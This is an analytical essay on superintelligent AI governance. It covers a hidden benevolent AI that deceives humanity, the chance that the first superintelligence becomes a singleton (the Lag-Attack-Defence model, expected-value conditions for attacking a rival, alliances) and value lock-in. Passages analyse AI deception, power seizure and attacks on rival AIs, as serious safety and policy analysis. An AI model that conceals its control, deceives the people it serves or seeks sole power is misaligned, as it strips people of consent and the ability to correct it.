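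Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, judged acts by their effect on everyone's happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he thought that it might be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, who made policy for people they did not think fit to discuss it. Sidgwick's position is consistent, and a hidden manager who cared only about happiness could adopt it, but as Williams implied, it has usually convinced people who rule over others.

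Tegmark ran a public survey and posted the answers of the first 14,866 people to take it, including a running breakdown of which of his twelve scenarios they preferred. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), the survey "drew" over 50,000 people, which may count visitors as well as respondents. A random sample of 14,866 would estimate any percentage to within about 0.8 points. But these respondents were people who found the institute's website or Tegmark's book and chose to answer, so their answers can't show what everyone else thinks, however many of them there were. The survey also has a problem specific to the protector god scenario. Respondents read that the AI would be hiding, so those who voted for it knew the secret and were choosing for people who wouldn't.

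In a poll of Americans that the Future of Life Institute released in 2025, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. These questions also weren't about how people would like to live afterwards. But a manager that nobody can overrule is not controllable, so most of the 64% would presumably object to one.

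### Purpose in a solved world

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do with themselves if machines could do everything better. In the milder of his two stages, machines take over paid work, and people fill their days with sport, cooking and their children. In the other, which he calls deep redundancy, people also lose the practical reasons for those activities. A drug keeps them fit without exercise, an AI chooses their furniture better than they could, and a robot may be a better parent.

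He answers that people could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes. A golfer has no practical need to get a ball into a hole and could carry it there by hand, but once she accepts the goal and the rules, she has a real reason to practise. Finally, some purposes come from other people and from traditions, and a machine cannot take these over, just as it cannot replace you when a friend wants a letter from you, even if it writes a better one.

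We have some evidence of what happens to people who lose necessary work, though none from a world like Bostrom's. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where almost everyone had lost their job when the textile mill closed. The villagers had far more free time, but borrowing from the workers' library fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging. They were also poor and ashamed, and nobody in Bostrom's utopia need be either. Still, Marienthal is a reason to doubt that people will use empty time well without help. A manager that wanted their lives to go well could openly provide that help.

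The protector god instead lets people believe that their work is necessary. Whether it is depends on what the AI would do if they failed. A scientist might spend thirty years on a malaria vaccine and succeed. If the AI would otherwise have slipped the idea to another laboratory that same year, the vaccinated children would have lived anyway, and she is wrong to think she saved them. If the AI would have let malaria continue, she did save them, but only because the AI, which could have ended the disease at any time, waited for her to do it. Human effort can matter more under a hidden manager only if the manager lets more people die when that effort fails.

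### The suffering it could prevent

Theologians have long faced a version of this charge, the problem of evil. It is hard to explain why a perfectly good God who can do anything would let children die of leukaemia. One traditional answer is that God cannot give people freedom without risking that they will misuse it. That might explain murder but not leukaemia. John Hick argued in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966) that people develop compassion and courage only in a world with real hardship. Other philosophers hold that God may have reasons humans cannot understand.

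A hidden manager lets some people suffer because helping them would expose it, so it can't claim the mysterious reasons sometimes attributed to God. Tegmark raises the comparison with theology himself and answers that the feeling of freedom makes people happier overall. The codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game* have a better excuse, because they let some people die to keep a secret that will save more lives later, while the protector god lets a child die to preserve other people's sense that they are in charge.

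A hidden manager might have to withhold less help than it first appears. The United Nations estimates that nearly 13 million children under five died in 1990 and about 4.8 million in 2023, and hardly anyone thought the decline was miraculous. A patient manager could reduce such deaths much further and let people credit vaccines and clean water. It would have to hold back only where its help would be conspicuous or would come sooner than human science could explain. But 4.8 million deaths a year is about 13,000 a day, so even a short delay to stay hidden would be terrible.

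Luck offers a rough standard for when to interfere. Stopping a parent from burning a child with a cigarette justifies the loss of freedom, but stopping one from scolding a child a little too harshly does not. An open manager could follow that standard consistently. It could also cure the leukaemia without interfering with anyone's choices. The hidden manager's only defence for refusing is that an open cure would take away people's sense of purpose, and if even half of Bostrom's remedies work, that loss is too small to justify a child's death. I think a kind machine would find this objection the hardest to answer, because it rests on the same kindness that led the machine to hide.

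### Exit, disclosure and amendment

The obvious exit right would let people leave for a place that the manager does not govern. Tegmark's benevolent dictator divides the Earth into sectors for different ways of living, including a pious one and a hedonistic one, and lets people move between them, but its basic rules apply in all of them. A real exit would require somewhere livable outside its reach. This would greatly improve consent, because those who stayed would have chosen to. If the manager could revoke the right, however, everyone who left would still be under its power, like Pettit's horse. The emigrants might also mistreat their children or build a rival superintelligence, and a kind manager would hesitate to let them do either. Under a hidden manager the right would be useless, because people would not know there was a regime to leave.

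Under disclosure on request, the hidden manager would tell the truth to anyone who sincerely asked, so it could not stay hidden for long. If one person in a million asked each year, 8,000 people would learn the truth in the first year, and some of them would talk. To keep its secret, the manager would have to erase their memories or answer only people who had agreed to forget. Nozick's machine suggests a way to do this fairly. Every two years, the manager could tell each adult everything, let them argue about it for a day, and ask whether they wanted to forget again. That would restore consent and some chance of correction. But some people might choose to remember, and the secret would then survive only if they didn't tell their neighbours.

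Giving humans the power to amend the rules would help most, if the manager could not refuse. The manager would then be closer to a civil servant than to a master, and machines would no longer set the limits of human life. If the manager merely chose to respect the votes, people would still depend on its goodwill, though they would notice when it stopped respecting them. The power to amend would do little to give people purpose, since few would vote to bring back malaria so that scientists could work on it. It also revives Luck's worry that a majority might vote for an atrocity. Constitutions can address this by making a few rules impossible to amend. Germany's Basic Law, for example, forbids any amendment that affects its principle of human dignity. Under a similar rule, Luck's decadent humans could not vote to attack the aliens, but they could still dismiss the machine that runs their hospitals.

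## Would the first superintelligence become the only power?

A superintelligence could keep or steer humanity for centuries only if no equal power stopped it. Many writers on AI have expected the first superintelligence to have no equals, because it could use its head start to prevent anyone from building a second.

### From a lead to a singleton

Suppose a company builds an AI that is as good at AI research as its own staff. The AI helps build a better one, which does the research faster and helps build one that is better still. If this recursive self-improvement speeds up, a lead of a few months over rivals could grow large enough for the company or its AI to create a singleton.

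In an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI takes a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach a "crossover point", after which most of its improvement comes from its own work, and three more to finish. If the leading project starts six months before the next one, it finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. But if the lead were two months, the rival would be a month past the crossover when the leader finished.

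People who build these systems make the argument too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). But a lead might not last, because the leader's improvement might slow or its rivals might learn to protect themselves before it was ready to act.

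### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned the argument into a simple model in a paper called "The Polarity Problem". They wrote it during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The center's profile page, *Simon Goldstein*, lists a journal for another of their papers but not for this one, so it is apparently still a draft.

The model has two AIs, both of which seek power and can plan how to get it. An attack is anything that permanently disables a rival that has no defence ready. Four lengths of time describe the situation:

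- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI exists until it is acting on its own and able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is the delay between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

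If the first AI's takeoff begins at time zero, it can attack at TT + AT at the earliest. The second AI begins LT later, so it cannot have a defence ready before LT + TT + DT. The first AI becomes the only power if its attack comes before that defence:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels out, which leaves:

AT < LT + DT

Suppose a rival reaches superintelligence ten days after the leader and then needs five days to build a defence, while the leader needs twelve days to carry out an attack. The leader wins with three days to spare, whether takeoff lasts a week or a year.

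This contradicts Bostrom's example, where the leader owes its advantage to the fast last stretch of takeoff. In the model, a defence works if and only if it is finished, so it doesn't matter how much more capable the leader has become. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that takeoff would matter if a more capable attacker had a better chance of success. It would also matter if the two AIs took off at different speeds. A rival that learned from the leader's methods might need sixty days instead of the leader's hundred, and so finish first even if it started thirty days later.

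The second AI survives only if it can defend itself faster than the leader can attack, by a margin greater than the lag. If there is any lag, a defence that takes as long as the attack will be too late. The leader is certain to win if defence takes longer than attack, or if the lag alone is longer than the attack.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to use the model with probabilities. In their example, someone expects a lag of months but attack and defence times of days, with defence about twice as quick as attack. This person assigns a 92% probability to the cases in which the leader is certain to win. In the other 8%, attack time is the longest of the three and the winner depends on the exact figures. On these estimates, the chance of a single power is at least 92%.

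They also work out two cases in which all three times are normally distributed. The leader wins if the margin, LT + DT − AT, is greater than zero. If the three times are independent, the margin is also normally distributed. Its mean is the mean lag plus the mean defence time minus the mean attack time, and its variance is the sum of the three variances. The table gives standard deviations (SD) in brackets, and the units could be days.

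| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Mean margin | SD of margin | Chance of one power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 | √11 ≈ 3.3 | Almost 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 | √19 ≈ 4.4 | About 0.003 |

In the first case, the mean margin is about 17 standard deviations above zero, so the leader practically always wins. In the second, the mean margin is 2.75 standard deviations below zero, so the leader wins about three times in a thousand.

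These answers are extreme partly because the inputs are so precise. Nobody could predict the length of an unprecedented attack to within a few days. Keeping the best guesses in the second case but raising the standard deviations to 12 for attack and 7 for lag would increase the chance of a single power from 0.3% to about 19%. The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for forecasting.

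### Is defence slower than attack?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that defence would take longer than attack. They rely on research in computer security, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose a program has a hundred flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The chance that the defender has found and fixed the flaw the attacker knows about is only 1%. But if both sides could find every flaw, the defender would fix them all, leaving the attacker none to use.

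Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this shift towards defence in 2019. It weakens the case for a single power, because superintelligences would presumably search very thoroughly. Attackers' current advantage, which some researchers dispute, may be a poor guide to a contest between two such machines.

People could also help the second AI before either takeoff begins. If engineers had fixed most of the weaknesses in their systems, the second AI would need less time to finish its defence. Limiting the resources available to all AIs could help too. In the draft's example, attack takes 100 units of time, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. Defence and lag total 101, so the leader just wins. If scarcer resources make attack and defence each take 50% longer while the lag stays at 51, attack takes 150 and defence and lag total 126, so both AIs survive.

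Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend such measures because they tentatively think many powers would be safer for humanity than one. But the measures would protect a hostile second AI just as well as a friendly one, so a friendly leader would find it harder to stop a dangerous rival.

### Would the leader choose to attack?

An AI that could win might still decide that attacking was not worth the risk. Let V be the value it places on winning, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of not attacking. If it thinks it would win with probability p, attacking has the higher expected value when pV + (1 − p)F is greater than N. In other words, it attacks if

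p > (N − F) / (V − F)

Suppose V is 100 and N is 50. If failure is worth 0, the AI attacks when it thinks it has more than a 50% chance of winning. If failure does it little harm and is worth 40, a 17% chance is enough. If failure is a disaster worth −900, it needs more than a 95% chance, so an AI that was 92% sure would hold back. Retaliation could make failure this bad, and so could losing trade with the AIs that survived.

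Whether an AI attacks a rival also depends on how much it values the outcome of not attacking. If it valued sole power at 100, a share of the world at 95 and failure at 0, it would need to be more than 95% sure of winning before it attacked. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest building AIs whose goals have an upper limit, or which care much less about the distant future, because such AIs would gain less from sole power. They expect an AI without such limits to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Its rival would nearly always prepare a defence, because it would lose everything if attacked without one.

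Additional rivals make an attack less attractive. If the leader has a 90% chance of beating each rival and the chances are independent, it has a 59% chance of beating all of them if there are five and a 35% chance if there are ten. It would also have to divide its resources among more targets, and if the attack failed, more survivors could retaliate. But the chances might not be independent. If all ten rivals relied on the same defence, a leader that could defeat one could probably defeat them all.

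Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue that an AI is less likely to attack a rival AI if it does not know which of them is ahead. It might be certain that six months separate them but only 50% confident that it leads. If it is behind, the rival may disable it while it is still preparing its attack, so it has a reason to prepare a defence instead.

The effect can be strong or weak, depending on how well attacks work. Suppose an AI thinks it leads with probability q, and that a leader's attack beats a defending rival with probability p. Let sole power be worth 100, survival alongside the rival 50 and defeat 0. Assume too that the rival will attack if it is in front and defend if it is behind. Then:

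- attacking is worth q(50 + 50p), because the AI loses everything if the rival was in front;
- defending is worth 50q + 50(1 − q)(1 − p), because a leader is safe and a laggard survives only if the rival's attack fails.

Attacking is better when p + q is greater than 1. If the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of leading, it attacks only if p is above 50%. But if p is 92%, it attacks even when it is only 10% confident that it leads. If the AI were behind, a defence would almost certainly come too late, so it has little to lose by attacking. Keeping AIs uncertain about their position would therefore deter attacks best where attacks were already unreliable.

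The model also assumes that the AIs cannot make a deal. War would harm both sides, so there should usually be some settlement that both prefer. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that the two sides may still fail to reach one, because each may have reasons to lie about its strength or because neither may be able to trust the other to keep its word. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would arise between AIs. If the weaker AI handed over resources in exchange for peace, the leader would still gain by attacking, and would now be stronger. They accept that the leader might keep an agreement if it gained enough from trade. Better information about each other's strength could also help the AIs agree, so secrecy may prevent some peaceful settlements as well as some attacks.

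### What makes a lead grow?

The Lag-Attack-Defence model takes attack time as given, but an AI far more capable than its rival could probably attack sooner. The capability gap from a three-month lead depends on the returns to self-improvement, meaning how much faster an AI improves as it becomes more capable.

Suppose an AI's capability, C, grows at a rate proportional to Cʳ. If r is 1, an AI twice as capable improves twice as fast. If r is ½, it improves only about 41% faster, a case of diminishing returns. Now suppose two AIs start three months apart, each at a capability of 1, and each reaches 4 in its first three months. If r is ½, the square root of C rises by 1 every three months. If r is 1, C quadruples every three months.

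| Months since the rival started | Diminishing returns: leader and rival | Leader's advantage | Linear returns: leader and rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 1 | 4 times | 4 and 1 | 4 times |
| 3 | 9 and 4 | 2.25 times | 16 and 4 | 4 times |
| 12 | 36 and 25 | 1.44 times | 1,024 and 256 | 4 times |
| 24 | 100 and 81 | 1.23 times | 262,144 and 65,536 | 4 times |

The rival stays exactly three months behind throughout, but the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's depends on r. The ratio shrinks with diminishing returns, stays at four with linear returns even though growth is exponential, and grows only if r is above 1. If r were 2, the leader's capability under the formula would become infinite one month after the rival started, when the rival had reached only 1.33. Real capability cannot be infinite, but the leader's advantage would grow very quickly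 until something slowed the leader down.

The absolute gap, by contrast, widens even with diminishing returns, from 3 to 19 in the table. Economists who study conflict sometimes model the chance of victory as depending on the ratio of the two sides' resources, and sometimes on the difference. If it depends on the difference, the leader could become more dangerous even while its rival was catching up in relative terms.

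A lead also gives a larger advantage when each round of improvement is short compared with the lead. If every round doubles capability, a lead of L months with rounds of T months makes the leader 2^(L/T) times as capable as the rival. For a three-month lead, that factor is about 1.4 with six-month rounds, 2 with three-month rounds, 8 with one-month rounds and about 8,000 with weekly rounds. The gain per round matters just as much, since three rounds of 10% would put the leader only 33% ahead.

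Early accounts of recursive self-improvement often assumed that an AI could improve itself in hours or even seconds. Training a successor to a current large model can take three to six months, so a company three months ahead would finish at most one training run before its rival began its own. Companies can improve the software around a model much faster than they can retrain the model, and an AI that learned continually, as people do, might not need retraining. But new chips, power stations and data centres would still take months or years to build.

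The leader must then turn its greater capability into power before the others catch up. Most ordinary ways of gaining power are too slow. Elections are years apart, and even a very profitable company would need a long time to buy out its competitors. A lead of a few months would therefore be decisive only if the leader had a much faster route to control that its rivals could not block.

### Is AI improving itself fast enough?

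AI already speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of its development work to AI systems. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that designs and builds its own successor without human help. The company thinks this has not happened yet and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

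In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most careful attempt to measure the feedback. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. As in the calculation above, the answer depends on whether an exponent is greater than 1. Growth slows if the exponent is below 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Earlier studies estimated that the exponent is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because new ideas get harder to find. AI might be different because it can do some of the research itself.

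The test multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. If the product were above 1, progress would accelerate by itself.

The first elasticity is the return to research. Researchers have estimated that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that reaching a given level of capability takes a third of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also triples each year, which makes the return ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The second elasticity is the effect of better algorithms on capability, which they put at about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare models. The third, and the hardest to measure, is the effect of more capable AI on research. For the product of the three to exceed 1, it must be more than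 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A gain of one point on the index would then have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since companies introduced coding agents, AI systems that write and test software by themselves. The product is then about 0.6, so progress would slow without more people and chips. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which vary a good deal. In one survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff put the gain from one of the company's models at roughly four times. But the reported gains have been rising.

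The conclusion also depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues use the estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, but also cite a tenfold estimate for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%. The estimated 9% would then be enough for acceleration. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort had also grown tenfold a year, the threshold would be back at 15%.

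In a 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They see several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but find none of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid one. The note gives their own view, not METR's.

An acceleration could stall if AI helped with only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power. If AI improved one step so much that it needed no computing power, the total would fall by half and then stop falling until somebody improved the other. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could have a similar effect.

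AI might also become superhuman at improving algorithms while improving much more slowly at everything else. Researchers can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but it takes much longer to learn whether a diplomatic strategy was wise. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish between capabilities that help AI research and those that matter in the wider economy. A company could have a huge lead in AI research capabilities without being much better than its rivals at gaining power.

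The point at which feedback becomes strong enough might be hard to detect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. This could begin before anyone noticed faster progress, and progress could also be fast for other reasons, such as more spending on chips.

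None of these studies measures the gap between companies. If AI progress accelerated at every company, one that was three months behind would still be three months behind, but the leader would make more progress in those months. If only the leader's progress accelerated, the gap in time would grow too. Shared methods would narrow the gap, because researchers change employers and publish papers, and some companies release models that anyone can download.

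Rounds of improvement currently take months, and the central estimate of the feedback is below the threshold, so a lead of a few months would probably not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage through self-improvement alone. I would not rely much on this judgement for the years ahead, because AI is making research faster and the threshold could be too high by half.

### Why a close race does not settle the matter

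OpenAI once had a clear lead in large language models, but several companies now compete closely with it. If this continued, the first superintelligence would have rivals not far behind, which makes a single power less likely. But in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leader wins if the time it needs to attack is less than its rivals' lag plus the time they need to build a defence (AT < LT + DT). If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins even when its rivals are only an hour behind.

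The gap in capability could also grow enormously even if the companies stayed equally far apart in time. If capability doubles once a year, a three-month lead makes a company only about 19% more capable than its rival. With weekly doublings, the same lead makes it about 8,000 times as capable. Whether a singleton emerged would depend on how large an advantage three months gave once AIs did most of the research, which a close race today doesn't show.

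Public comparisons of AI models can hide a lead. A company may use its best model internally for months before selling access to it. Two companies whose products get the same test scores may also differ greatly in how much their AIs contribute to research.

The race to build superintelligence is also weak evidence about which view of the future is right. Companies that expect the winner to take everything have a strong reason to race, whether or not they are right. We would see competition too if superintelligence were going to be an ordinary competitive industry.

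Rival companies that reach superintelligence within days of each other could still become parts of one power. A government could take over all the laboratories in its country, or the AIs could bind themselves to a common code like the one Bostrom imagined.

A leader that didn't win at once could still pull ahead later. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower feedback loop in which better AI earns more money, the money pays for more chips, and the chips make the AI better still. If the returns from this loop did not diminish, an AI with slightly more money and energy than its rivals could outgrow them over decades without ever having a decisive lead, unless they combined against it.

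## Which arrangement would last?

If one power outgrows its rivals slowly, they have time to respond. They might combine against it, submit to it or merge with it, and only combining against it would keep several powers in existence. *Paths to singleton*, an online essay about how the rise of advanced AI might end, argues that several powers can become one, but that a single power (a "singleton") never turns back into several, because it has both the motive and the means to stop an equal from appearing.

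If that is right, even a small chance of union in each century makes union almost certain over long enough periods. If several powers have a 1% chance of uniting in any century, the chance that they have united is 63% after 10,000 years and over 99% after 50,000. But if a singleton also had a 1% chance of breaking up in any century, the world would spend half its time under one power in the long run. If break-up were a tenth as likely as union, that share would be about 91%.

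### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom calls the prediction that a singleton will eventually form the "singleton hypothesis". He supports it with a historical trend towards fewer, larger political units, which would end in a single unit if it continued. People lived first in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since added regional alliances and international organisations. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that the number of independent political units had fallen from several hundred thousand in 1000 BC to fewer than two hundred.

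The trend toward larger political units has not continued steadily. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because colonial empires broke up. Every earlier union also had outsiders to fear and trade with, which a world union would not. The trend is therefore better evidence that political units will be large than that there will be only one.

Bostrom expects surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to help a central authority, and cryptography to help people evade one. He also thinks a catastrophe could create support for a singleton, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. However, even those wars did not persuade the strongest states to let either body overrule them. The League's council normally needed unanimity, and five countries can veto decisions of the UN Security Council.

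### One power at 40 per cent, three at 20

Growth might produce a single power without anyone's agreement, because wealth helps a power grow further. Human empires and companies eventually lose some of this advantage because managers pursue their own interests and information gets lost on its way to the top. An AI that ran as many copies with the same goals would have less trouble with disloyal managers, and its copies could share information far faster than people can. It might therefore keep the benefits of size for much longer.

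The largest power still has to grow faster than the rest to increase its share of the world's resources. If it has 40%, three others have 20% each, and all four grow at the same rate, their shares never change. If it grows by 5% a year and the others by 4%, it will match the three of them combined after about 42 years.

Until then, the three can defeat it if they act together. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat in which each side loses forces at a rate proportional to the size of the enemy's. If the larger side begins with A and the smaller with B, the larger side wins with √(A² − B²) left. A leader with 40 beats three rivals of 20 if it fights them one at a time, with about 35 left after the first war, 28 after the second and 20 after the third. If the three fight together, they have 60 against 40, and they destroy the leader with about 45 left.

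The leader's best hope is to divide its three rivals by inviting one to help it seize the other two's resources. Together, the pair would have 60 against 40. But if they split the gains equally, the leader ends with 60 and its ally with 40, and the ally is the next victim. A sensible ally would therefore demand 30 of the 40 they seize, which would leave each with 50, and the leader would face one equal rival instead of three weaker ones.

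In strategy games, a player who pulls ahead soon faces an alliance, and long games often settle into two blocs of similar strength. European states formed similar alliances against Louis XIV and Napoleon. Such alliances failed in ancient China, where the state of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one at a time between 230 and 221 BC. The rivals had made alliances against Qin for generations, but Qin bribed their ministers and offered the states separate deals, and each state preferred to leave the resistance to the others.

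AIs could probably coordinate better than those six kingdoms, because they could confer instantly and would not forget a threat that took forty years to mature. But they would still have to know how strong the leader was, and a leader that hid its growth might become too strong to stop before anyone objected. Coalitions are therefore most likely to preserve several powers if growth is slow enough for rivals to track and eventually brings diminishing returns. If the leader's resources doubled every month, its rivals might not have time to negotiate.

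### Union by treaty, merger or copying

A standoff between blocs is expensive, so they might prefer to end it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how AI powers could unite by treaty to save what they spend on weapons, avoid the risk of war and divide the resources of space. Human states rarely unite this way because they cannot be sure that others will keep their promises. AIs might be able to inspect one another's goals, or jointly build an enforcement agency whose only goal was compliance with the treaty.

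Such an agency would need enough force to defeat any signatory. If the agency also controlled the main features of the world, the treaty would have created a singleton, even if the signatories kept their territories and never thought of themselves as its subjects. The signatories would also have to be sure that nobody had hidden an AI before the inspectors arrived.

*Paths to singleton* considers a closer union, in which two AIs combine their goals. If the weaker AI holds 30% of their joint resources, the stronger one could rewrite itself to spend up to 30% of the total on the weaker one's goals. The exact share would depend on what each could get by fighting. Suppose the stronger AI is sure to win a war that would destroy 20% of the total. War would leave it with 80% and the weaker AI with nothing, so both would gain from any merger that gives the weaker AI more than nothing but less than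 20%.

Conquest has often not been worthwhile for humans, because much of what people can produce depends on their skill and cooperation. A conquering AI could avoid this problem by copying its own software onto the loser's computers. The weaker AI could respond by designing its hardware and algorithms to become useless if captured. The stronger AI would then gain little from an attack, which would strengthen the weaker one's position in negotiations.

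Groups of identical minds could also produce a single ruling power. Bostrom's book describes copies that care more about a common goal than about their own survival, and so behave like the cells of one organism. They could trust each other with secrets and weapons, and an organisation staffed by them might grow until it absorbed or outcompeted the rest. This depends on what the copied mind wants. Copies of someone who wants to protect forests would share that goal, but copies of someone who wants to be rich would be rivals, because each would want the money for itself.

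### Would separate minds survive competition?

Even without a treaty or a conqueror, competition might eliminate all but one kind of mind. In a simple model of selection, each design's share of the population is proportional to e^(βS), where S measures how well the design competes and β measures how harsh the competition is. If two designs score 1.00 and 0.99, the better one makes up about 52% of the population when β is 10, but outnumbers the other by about 22,000 to one when β is 1,000.

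But a design's score may depend on which others are common. In 1996, the biologists Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported that male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males get into the orange males' large territories by looking like females. When one type becomes common, the type that beats it gains an advantage, so no type takes over. If a population has a stable mixture, harsher competition can even protect variety, because it returns the population to that mixture faster.

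General intelligence might break such cycles. Humans can't outswim dolphins, but they can build submarines. If a more intelligent AI could carry out every strategy available to a less intelligent one, and others too, no special skill would protect the less intelligent AI for long. But intelligence uses energy and hardware, and beyond some point the gains from more intelligence may not justify using more of them. A more intelligent rival also can't copy a strategy that depends on holding a particular position, such as giving orders that people obey only because they come from the president.

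A single mind that won could still contain great variety. It might create millions of specialists, as a human body contains neurons and liver cells, but they would have no resources or goals of their own. If a specialist began to serve itself, the mind would try to destroy it, as a body tries to destroy a cancer. Separate minds would last only if they could do something that one mind could not reproduce internally. Exploration is plausibly one such thing, because an independent researcher can pursue an idea that every part of the ruling mind considers foolish.

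### Would one power stay one?

Qin ruled China for about fifteen years after its victory. After the First Emperor died in 210 BC, two officials forged a message from him to put a weaker son on the throne. Conscripts who expected to be executed for arriving late then began a rebellion, and the dynasty was over by 206 BC.

Advanced AI might remove all of these weaknesses. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions could become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate intelligent action would interrupt them. A ruler's goals could survive the ruler's death unchanged, because computers can store an exact copy of them. An institution could even preserve values too complicated to write in a constitution by storing an entire AI that holds them, which later officials could run and consult about cases nobody had foreseen.

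Error correction would keep the stored goals the same. Suppose the goals fill a trillion bits, three copies are kept, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping in a year. Once a year, a computer compares the copies and changes any bit that disagrees with the majority. The majority is wrong about a given bit only if at least two of its three copies have flipped, which has a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁹)², or 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Across a trillion bits, the chance that any error survives is about three in a million per year.

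| Number of copies | Average time until an error survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 9 hours |
| 3 | About 330,000 years |
| 5 | About 100 trillion years |
| 7 | About 3 × 10²² years |

The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. A war could destroy five copies in one city, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend spreading them out. A fault in the program that compares the copies could also corrupt all of them at once.

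Enforcement has been harder for human rulers because they need soldiers and police, whose loyalty is never certain. A ruler with AI enforcers could copy one that had passed every test and use the copies everywhere. The ruler could also replace each copy with a fresh one before long experience changed its outlook, so rebels would have no enforcers to win over. Bostrom thought surveillance and mind-control technology might also make a singleton "perpetually stable" by preventing internal challenges from forming.

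These mechanisms would protect a ruler only if the enforcers shared its goals when it first copied them. If their training had left a hidden flaw, copying would spread the flaw to every garrison, and the copies might all rebel in the same circumstances. Human armies, by contrast, contain some soldiers who disagree with anyone plotting a rebellion.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because lock-in might fix the character of societies for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called lock-in one of the weakest points in his case and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* fills in much of the missing detail, but nobody can test a claim about a million years of political stability in advance.

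### God Hates Singletons

*God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Palladium, argues against the idea of a lasting singleton. It claims that no mind or government has ever been fully unified, and that founding concepts become obsolete as a society changes. Americans valued liberty in the eighteenth century, but they then changed their society so much that the word no longer gives clear guidance. A superintelligence would change the world far more, so its founding concepts would become obsolete faster.

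Error correction can preserve a ruler's instructions, but it cannot determine how they apply to new cases. If the instruction is to protect humans, identical copies of that instruction would not establish whether "human" covers a person's uploaded mind or a descendant with a redesigned brain. Officials could consult the stored AI, but its answer might depend on how they described a world it had never seen. Two departments could brief two exact copies of the founder differently and receive opposite rulings.

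Palladium's essay also predicts that factions will form. A ruler unsure whether to rely on conventional industry or on self-replicating machines may have to build both on a large scale to find out which works better. Each project then has its own staff and territory, and its staff have a reason to want the other project closed. Soldiers, intelligence agencies and cities also have different practical needs, even if they share ultimate values. Fear of an enemy can hold such groups together, but a singleton has no outside enemy, so its factions compete for independence and sometimes fight.

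That is the essay's best argument against treating the world's last union as just another step in a historical trend, but it relies heavily on human experience. Generals and ministers quarrel partly because each wants power and fears what would happen without it. Copies that ran two departments and cared only about a shared goal would have no such motive. They might disagree about facts, but they could pool their evidence and accept a decision that went against them.

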